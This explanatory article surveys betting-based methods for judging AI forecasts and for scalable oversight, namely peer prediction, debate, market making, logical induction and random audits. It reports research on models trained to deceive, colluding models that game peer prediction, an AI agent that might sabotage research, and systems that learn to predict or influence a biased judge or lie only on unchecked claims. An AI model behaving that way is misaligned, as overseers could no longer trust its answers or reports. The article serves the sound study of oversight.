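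The e-process guarantee holds only if the final report is right on average, given everything the bettors know. Suppose a share pays r dollars, where r is the final report, instead of $1 or nothing. If B's probability is correct and r equals it on average, every bet against B is still fair, so the proof of Ville's inequality still works. But suppose B correctly gives 60% to each of a series of events and every market closes at 70%. A rival who anticipates this and says 70% gains 0.7 ln(0.7/0.6) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.4), or 0.0216, on every question. After 139 questions the rival is certain to be 20 times as rich as B. If real outcomes settled the bets, Ville's inequality would limit the chance of this to at most 5%.

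An evaluator can at least stop forecasters from influencing the report that settles their bets. In a variant that Srinivasan and colleagues describe, forecasters in one market are paid according to reports from a second market that they can't see. This gives them some incentive to move their reports towards what everyone believed at the start, but the incentive fades when the second market has enough independent information. The variant doesn't protect against errors that both markets share.

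### Language models scored on each other's answers

Peer prediction applies the same principle to written answers. In slides on the method, Qiu and colleagues illustrate it by asking how many times a circle of radius 1 turns as it rolls once around a circle of radius 3. The answer is four, though three seems obvious. Someone who knows this can predict that others will say three, but someone who believes three has no reason to expect the answer four. Because better-informed people can predict the answers of less-informed people but not vice versa, an observer may be able to tell who knows more without knowing the answer.

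Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, built a scoring method for language models on this idea. Several models, the participants, answer a question. A separate model, the expert, estimates how likely it was that one participant, the target, would give the answer it gave. It makes the estimate once without help and once after reading the answer of another participant, the source. The source's score is

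ln P(target's answer, given source's answer) − ln P(target's answer).

If the source's answer raises the expert's probability from 1% to 4%, the source scores ln 4, or about 1.39. The method repeats this for every pair of participants. Nobody needs to know the correct answer, and the expert doesn't have to be able to find it.

Qiu and colleagues prove that if all the models start from the same beliefs, answering honestly is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any model a higher average reward. They also prove that honesty is approximately an equilibrium when the models' starting beliefs differ, as long as there are many participants and experts whose beliefs come from the same population.

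Researchers tested peer prediction on 37,079 questions from 85 fields, such as mathematics, medicine and law. In one experiment, they trained Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, to give deceptive answers. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores, using an expert with only 135 million parameters. This restored most of the lost accuracy and worked better than training on the verdicts of a language model that judged the answers directly, even when that model had 7 billion parameters.

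Peer prediction became more resistant to deception as the participants grew larger relative to the expert, and it still worked when they were more than 100 times larger. Direct judging was worse than guessing at identifying deceptive models 5 to 20 times the judge's size. Qiu and colleagues explain the increased resistance by comparing the expert to a juror. A juror who can't work out the answer alone has to rely more on the witness, so a false statement does more harm to the juror's predictions and lowers the witness's score more.

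The pattern also appears when they compare scores with correctness. The table gives the correlation for participants with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

| Size of expert or judge, in billions of parameters | Peer prediction | Direct judging |
|---|---|---|
| 0.135 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.36 | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Peer prediction works better than direct judging when the expert is small, and worse when it is large. It is therefore most useful when no judge is nearly as capable as the models being evaluated, and a stronger expert can make peer prediction worse. All the correlations are low, partly because correctness is a yes-or-no measure. The results are only indirect evidence about forecasts that never resolve, because the questions had known answers and the models are far weaker than those of late 2026.

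Colluding models are harder to deal with. In a test with four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive models scored worse than honest ones when only one participant was deceptive, but better when two or three were. Deception was less successful against a 0.36-billion-parameter expert, though results were mixed when three of the four participants were deceptive. Qiu and colleagues recommend large and diverse groups. These also help with another weakness, which is that a model has no incentive to reveal information no other model has, because it won't help the expert predict the other participants. Their slides describe these remedies as closer to heuristics than to robust solutions.

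Peer prediction scores can also be interpreted as bets. Before the logarithm is taken, each score is the payoff per dollar to a bettor who reads the source's answer and bets on the target's at the expert's original odds. This payoff is therefore an e-value for the claim that those odds were correct, and a large one is evidence that the two answers are connected. It doesn't show why they are connected. Two models that learned the same mistake can predict each other's answers as well as two that learned the truth, which may partly explain why the method's results were uneven across subjects. The correlation between average score and accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics but −0.56 in general knowledge, where higher scores went with less accurate answers.

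## Using bets to oversee claims humans cannot check

Judging forecasts that never resolve is part of the wider problem of scalable oversight, which is how weak judges can supervise AI systems whose proofs, programs and research reports people struggle to check. The standard training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), rewards a model for answers that people rate highly, so it also rewards convincing mistakes when raters can't tell them from correct answers.

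Several proposals replace the rating with a contest that a weak judge can referee. Each works like a bet:

| Proposal | Who bets | What settles the bet |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | two AI systems, against each other | a human's verdict |
| Prover-estimator debate | a prover, against an estimator's probabilities | the estimator's later probabilities and, in the last round, human judgement |
| Market making | an adversary, against a predictor's probability | what a human believes after reading the arguments |
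| Logical induction | every fast trading program, against the market price | formal proofs |
| Verification-falsification bets | traders on both sides of a claim | a fact that anyone can check |

### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a zero-sum game in which two AI systems answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human decides which system gave the most true and useful information. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues treat this claim as something to test, since it may hold only in some settings.

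Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes below 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). The judge can only add small numbers and check whether a single number is prime. Alice has to divide her total between the two halves of the range. She correctly counts four primes from 0 to 7, so she has to claim three from 8 to 15, and Bob challenges that half. She then claims one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15, and Bob challenges the second group. After two more splits Alice is left claiming that 15 is prime, and the judge can see that it is 3 × 5. For the primes below a million, a debate takes about twenty splits, while a judge working alone would have to check a million numbers.

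Irving and colleagues prove that a judge who can only do quick calculations can settle any problem in the class PSPACE by judging a debate between two agents who play perfectly. A computer can solve these problems with a moderate amount of memory, though it may need an enormous amount of time. Their only experiment was much simpler. A classifier that saw six pixels of a handwritten digit identified 59.4% of digits correctly, and 88.9% when two debating agents chose the pixels.

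The proof assumes both debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob can always find the false half. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a case where he can't. Alice claims a huge number is prime, although it is the product of two large primes. She divides the possible factors into ranges and says none of the ranges contains a factor. Both debaters know from a standard test that one of the ranges must contain a factor, but finding out which would mean factoring the number, and nobody knows a fast way to do that. Bob has to guess which range to challenge, so he usually loses even though he is right. Similar arguments appeared in earlier debate experiments. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids the problem, but only by requiring the debaters to write out the full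 argument in a form a human could check.

### Betting on an estimator's errors

In prover-estimator debate, Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives each one a probability instead of having to find the flaw. Alice then picks a subclaim and bets that Bob's probability is too low or too high. To settle the bet, the protocol breaks that subclaim into smaller ones, draws answers to them at random using Bob's probabilities for each, and works out what those answers imply about the subclaim. Alice therefore profits if Bob's probabilities contradict each other in the direction she predicted. In the last round, human judgement replaces Bob's probabilities.

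Suppose one of Alice's ten ranges contains a factor and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each range a 90% chance of containing no factor. If Alice picks a range at random and bets that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so she breaks even on average. She does no better by betting that 90% is too high. The only other payment she can get is a small one at the start, if a random draw from Bob's probability for the main claim matches her answer. She seldom gets it because Bob knows that the number isn't prime.

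Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two results. An honest prover with a suitable argument can expect at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ against any estimator, where d is the number of levels of subclaims and ρ measures how fragile the argument is. For any prover, there is also an estimator who holds the prover's average payoff to

(the prover's chance of being right)/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η,

where η is an error that the estimator can shrink by computing more.

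An argument has fragility ρ if, when each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. If two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, the claim that most studies do has a ρ of 4. A proof with ten steps that must all be right has a ρ of 10. Bob can defeat a fragile argument, even a correct one, by slightly doubting many of its subclaims. The protocol therefore rejects some true claims to avoid accepting false ones. The paper's July 2026 revision corrects an earlier definition of fragility that made its main theorem wrong.

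With a ρ of 4 and a depth of five, the guaranteed payoff is only 1/4,096, so the estimator's error must be even smaller. The upper bound on the estimator's computation grows with the inverse square of that error and includes a factor of 2³ᵠ for q subclaims, which is about a billion when q is 10. The bound is lower for arguments with few levels and few subclaims at each, though real debates may need much less computation than it allows.

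Winning debates honestly is also not enough to make a system safe. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, 2025) considers an AI research agent that might sabotage its company's work. The case for trusting the agent rests on four claims: it is good at debate, being good at debate makes it mostly honest, it stays honest after release, and its work can tolerate some errors. Theorems about debate support the second claim, but they assume the final human judgement is correct.

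### A market in what a human will conclude

*AI safety via market making* (Hubinger, 2020) uses a predictor and an adversary. The predictor estimates the probability that a human will answer yes to a question at the end of the process. The adversary then shows the human whatever argument would move them furthest from that prediction, and the two repeat this until the prediction stops changing.

If the predictor says 40% and the adversary can make an argument that would move the human to 70%, the adversary is like a trader who buys shares at 40 cents and makes them worth 70. An argument that moves the human to 10% is profitable too, because shares in "no" rise from 60 cents to 90. The adversary has no profitable moves left only when the prediction already accounts for every argument the adversary could make. The developer then keeps the predictor and discards the adversary.

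An adversary that plans ahead could release its information in small pieces and profit from each. Hubinger therefore requires both models to optimise only for their next step, and suggests using the predictor to help check that they do. The post contains no theorem or experiment. One commenter objects that the human has to reach the right conclusion from the arguments, whereas the judge of a debate only has to recognise the better of two arguments. For example, if a human can add only two numbers at a time, a debate about the sum of 1,024 numbers takes ten splits, while market making takes about a thousand steps.

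The human could shorten the process by trusting the predictor's answers for each half of the list. This is safe if every claim rests on simpler ones. Otherwise the reasoning can be circular. For example, the predictor could support "8 − 5 = 2" with "2 + 5 = 8" and support "2 + 5 = 8" with "8 − 5 = 2".

*From Competition to Coordination* (2025) applies market making to groups of language models, which trade claims until the price reflects their collective belief. In either version, the price shows the opinion people or models settle on, which may be wrong. Hubinger acknowledges that false arguments could convince the human more than true ones.

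### Bets settled by proofs and facts

Logical induction replaces the human with a program that proves theorems. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) describes a market where a share in a mathematical sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true. The share's price is the market's probability for that sentence. The traders are all the programs that run reasonably fast, and the market passes the test if no trader can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. *Logical Induction* (2016) proves that a computer program can run a market that passes this test.

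Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024) outline the proof in *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*. Each trader can spend only their own money. The market pools all the traders' orders and sets prices at which the pool buys almost nothing, so the pool can't get rich. No single trader can become endlessly rich either, because if one did, the pool would too, since the other traders can't lose more than they have.

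Some sentences never get a proof, so the market values each trader's shares under every combination of answers that fits the proofs so far. If someone has proved "P or Q", a share in P and a share in Q are together worth at least $1. The market finds its prices by brute force, so it is a theoretical model, not a practical tool. It also works within a single formal theory and cannot use facts about the world.

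Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh's proposal covers claims that no single observation can prove or disprove. For example, the claim "there is a largest whole number" is false, but someone who checks only the numbers up to 100 will find a largest one, and so will someone who checks up to a million. A bet settled by such checks would pay the wrong side every time. In a verification-falsification game, the side that says the claim is true must name candidates, such as 10 and 500. The other side then names numbers to compare them with, such as 501. Anyone can see that both candidates are smaller than 501, so the second side wins $1. Traders buy and sell the right to play each side, and the price serves as a probability.

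Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that no trader can exploit this market and that every price settles in the long run. The price approaches $1 if some program can win the "true" side against every opposing program, and $0 if some program can do the same for the "false" side. Some claims are true even though no program can find the winning moves, and the theorem doesn't determine where their prices settle. They also show that this gap is unavoidable, because no computable payment rule can track the truth of all sufficiently complex claims. In a real market, the price might also depend on how hard it is to find good moves for each side.

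### Does honesty pay?

When a human or a weaker AI model settles the bets, arguing for the truth has to earn more than arguing for a falsehood. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, measure this with the agent score difference,

ln(judge's probability for the true answer when the agent argues for it) − ln(judge's probability for the false answer when the agent argues for that).

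If the judge would give 80% to the true answer and 60% to the false one, the difference is 0.29.

Earlier studies of debate measured how often the judge was right, which can be misleading. Suppose the judge always believes the agent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer more than 90% of the time, so this judge would be right more than 90% of the time without providing any oversight. The agent score difference would be zero, because the agent would score just as well when it argued for a wrong answer.

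Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tested several methods on 100 school maths problems. GPT-4o mini was the judge, and the agents were stronger models, some of which had a calculator. They used a version of the measure based on Brier scores, where 2 is the maximum and 0 means that agents gain nothing by being honest.

| Method | Agent score difference |
|---|---|
| Debate (four versions) | 1.366 to 1.423 |
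| Judge decides alone | 1.235 |
| Judge reads one agent's argument, as in RLHF | 1.229 |
| Judge can question that agent (four versions) | 0.283 to 0.367 |

Debate scored highest, but by a small margin. The judge's score without any help corresponds to an average probability of 81% for the right answer, compared with about 85% for debates in which both sides argue at once. With 100 questions and one judge, that gap may not be reliable. Letting the judge question a single agent lowered the score by much more than that, which suggests that the conversation gave the agent more chances to mislead the judge. Adding more turns to a debate made no difference, perhaps because the problems were too simple to need them. Honesty was a bigger advantage when the debaters were more persuasive, which is encouraging for using debate with stronger models.

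The dishonest agents in these tests were ordinary models instructed to argue for a wrong answer, and a model with its own reasons to deceive might be better at it. Even if honesty wins on average, lying could still win on some types of claim, and an agent trying to win will look for those claims.

### When the judge is wrong

Suppose each claim in some field has a 30% chance of being true. The judge accepts every true claim and also three in seven of the false ones, so it says yes 60% of the time. One forecaster gives each claim its true probability of 30%. Another predicts the judge and says 60%. If the judge's verdicts settle the bets, the second forecaster's log wealth relative to the first grows on average by

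0.6 ln(0.6/0.3) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.7) = 0.19

per claim. It leads by 20 to 1 after about 16 claims. If the truth settled the bets instead, the honest forecaster would gain 0.18 per claim and reach the same lead just as quickly.

In a long contest, even a slight bias in the judge can make the honest forecaster lose. If the judge said yes 35% of the time, a forecaster who predicted that rate exactly would be 20 times as rich as the honest one after about 520 claims.

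The judge says yes 60% of the time, so the test correctly rejects 30% as the probability of a yes. Ville's inequality still holds for the judge's verdicts, but an evaluator who treats the result as evidence about the claims themselves will pick the wrong forecaster. A developer who rewards models for winning such bets will train them to predict the judge, and possibly to influence it.

### Random audits

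Evaluators can avoid this problem if they have a reliable check, even if they lack the resources to use it on every claim. All forecasters submit sealed probabilities, and the evaluators then pick claims at random to audit. The audit settles the bets on those claims, and everyone gets their stakes back on the rest.

This test remains valid because the wealth ratio is still an e-process for the claim that B's probabilities are correct. Returned stakes leave wealth unchanged, as they do when a conditional question's condition fails, and the true answer settles every other bet. The random draw doesn't depend on the answer, so it can't favour either side.

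But auditing a smaller fraction of claims doesn't reduce the number of audits needed. If the evaluator audits a fraction f of claims, and each audited claim adds g on average to the log of the ratio of two forecasters' wealth, the ratio reaches 20 to 1 after about ln(20)/(fg) claims. About ln(20)/g of those are audited, whatever the value of f. In the example, the honest forecaster needs about 16 audits to become 20 times as rich as the one who predicts the judge, which takes about 16 claims if the evaluator audits all of them and about 160 if it audits 10%. Forecasters whose predictions are closer together need far more audits. By the earlier sample-size formula, detecting an error of five percentage points takes about 600.

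Returning the stakes on unaudited claims is essential. Suppose an evaluator instead audits 10% of claims and lets the judge settle the other 90%. If the chance of a "yes" is 30% from an audit and 60% from the judge, the chance that a bet pays out on "yes" is 0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 60% = 57%, so 57% is the most profitable forecast. Forecasters also have to submit their forecasts before the claims to audit are drawn. Otherwise, they could forecast honestly on the audited claims and give forecasts the judge would agree with on the others.

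Evaluators may want to aim audits at the most informative claims. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, study a similar problem, in which an evaluator estimates a model's average accuracy on a fixed set of questions by checking some of them. Their betting test stays valid if the rule for choosing questions uses only earlier results and gives every question some chance of being picked. But the test must give extra weight to rarely picked questions to keep the estimate unbiased, which forces the bettor to make smaller bets. If the least likely question has a tenth of the chance it would have in a uniform draw, the largest safe bet against the hypothesis that average accuracy is 50% shrinks by a factor of seven. On some of their datasets, choosing questions uniformly at random beat the more elaborate rules.

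### Combining audits with a cheap judge

A biased judge's verdicts on unaudited claims can still be useful if the evaluator can use audits to measure the bias. In the example, the judge's verdicts make the honest forecaster's Brier score look 0.09 worse than its rival's. The evaluator can compare the verdicts with the truth on audited claims and find that they understate the honest forecaster's lead by 0.18 on average. Adding 0.18 to the apparent lead of −0.09 gives the true lead of 0.09.

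*Adaptive Prediction-Powered AutoEval with Reliability and Efficiency Guarantees* (Park, Zecchin and Simeone, 2025) builds a betting test on this idea. The test checks whether a model's error rate is below some limit, using a few human labels and an AI judge's error estimates for many other cases. For each labelled case, it takes the true error, adds the judge's average estimate over a batch of unlabelled cases, and subtracts the judge's estimate for the labelled case. The result is right on average however bad the judge is, but a bad judge makes it so noisy that the evaluator would do better using the human labels alone.

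Their method, R-AutoEval+, therefore spreads its money over several bettors who give the judge different weights, from 0 (ignore it) to 1 (use it fully). It gives more money to the bettors who have earned the most so far. Park and colleagues prove that when the permitted risk of error is low enough, the method needs no more labels on average than either ignoring the judge or relying on it fully, and that it needs fewer if the judge is accurate enough.

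In one simulation, the model's error rate was 10%, the limit was 12%, and there were ten unlabelled cases for every labelled one. The last column gives the theoretical reduction in the estimate's variance at the best weight. The number of labels needed falls by a similar proportion or somewhat less.

| Judge agrees with humans | Weight the method settled on | Reduction in variance |
|---|---|---|
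| 99% | about 0.9 | 82% |
| 90% | about 0.5 | 35% |
| 70% | about 0 | 6% |

At 90% agreement, using the judge fully would increase the variance by about 20%. The savings are therefore large only when the judge is nearly as good as the audit, and oversight is hardest when it isn't. The method also assumes that the labelled and unlabelled cases come from the same population, so an evaluator can't audit the easy claims and apply the correction to the hard ones.

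Some systems also use AI judges to decide when to stop searching for an answer. A generator proposes solutions, a verifier that needs little compute scores them, and the search ends when one passes. If the verifier wrongly accepts 1% of bad solutions and the generator submits 100 of them, at least one will pass about 63% of the time. A generator that learns from its rejections may get a bad solution accepted sooner.

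*Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* (Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut, 2026) uses past searches with known outcomes to limit such errors. For example, the verifier's scores for a new solution are shuffled among those for 99 past solutions that turned out to be wrong. A bettor spreads $1 over the 100 positions and receives 100 times the amount placed on the new solution's position. If the new solution is also wrong, its scores look like the others and the bettor can expect at most $1 back, so the payout is an e-value. A large payout is evidence that the solution is correct.

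The payout can't exceed 100 in this case, which may not be enough. Suppose an evaluator wants at most 10% of accepted solutions to be wrong on average and divides that allowance equally among 50 rounds. The first acceptance then requires a payout of 500, so the evaluator needs at least 499 past failures from that round. Hegazy and colleagues use past searches to make the thresholds less strict. They tested the method on protein design, using a fast structure predictor as the verifier and treating the predictions of the slower AlphaFold 3 as the truth. The generator may respond to the verifier in any way during a search, but the new search has to come from the same distribution as the old ones, so a developer who upgrades the generator would need to collect new labelled searches.

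### Claims no audit can reach

Some claims cannot be checked directly, but an experiment can provide evidence about them. *Agent Evaluation Without Ground Truth* (Cho, Lindon and Kallus, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that changes a website to make people use it more. Nobody can observe the effect on all users, and an AI judge's opinion may be biased. Corrections like Park and colleagues' don't help because they need at least a few true labels.

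Cho and colleagues instead test each change on a sample of users and calculate e-values for and against the claim that it helped. They combine these into limits on the number of helpful changes. Suppose the e-values against the claim are 1, 6 and 21 for three changes. In a simple version of the upper limit, a change with e-value e counts as 1 − 0.1 × (e − 1), or as zero if that is negative, with the 0.1 chosen beforehand. The three changes count as 1, 0.5 and 0, so the upper limit is 1.5 helpful changes. On average, this limit is at least as high as the true number, even if the agent plans each change after seeing the earlier results.

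Other claims don't even allow an experiment. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh mention the claim that Bob committed a crime. No future observation will settle it directly, but if it is true, other events become more likely, such as new evidence turning up or office supplies going missing at Bob's next job. Forecasters can bet on those events. Someone still has to decide how strongly each event counts as evidence of the crime, and Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh leave open how a market could do this.

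When the audit rate for a type of claim is zero, forecasters can say anything about those claims without affecting their wealth. An evaluator who trusts the winner on such claims assumes that it answers them as carefully as claims that somebody might check. Evaluators can test this assumption with claims that look uncheckable but can be audited later, such as the results of experiments not yet published. However, a capable system might recognise which claims nobody will ever check and answer only those dishonestly. Peer prediction and consistency checks apply to every claim, but they can miss errors that all the systems share, and colluding systems can manipulate peer prediction.
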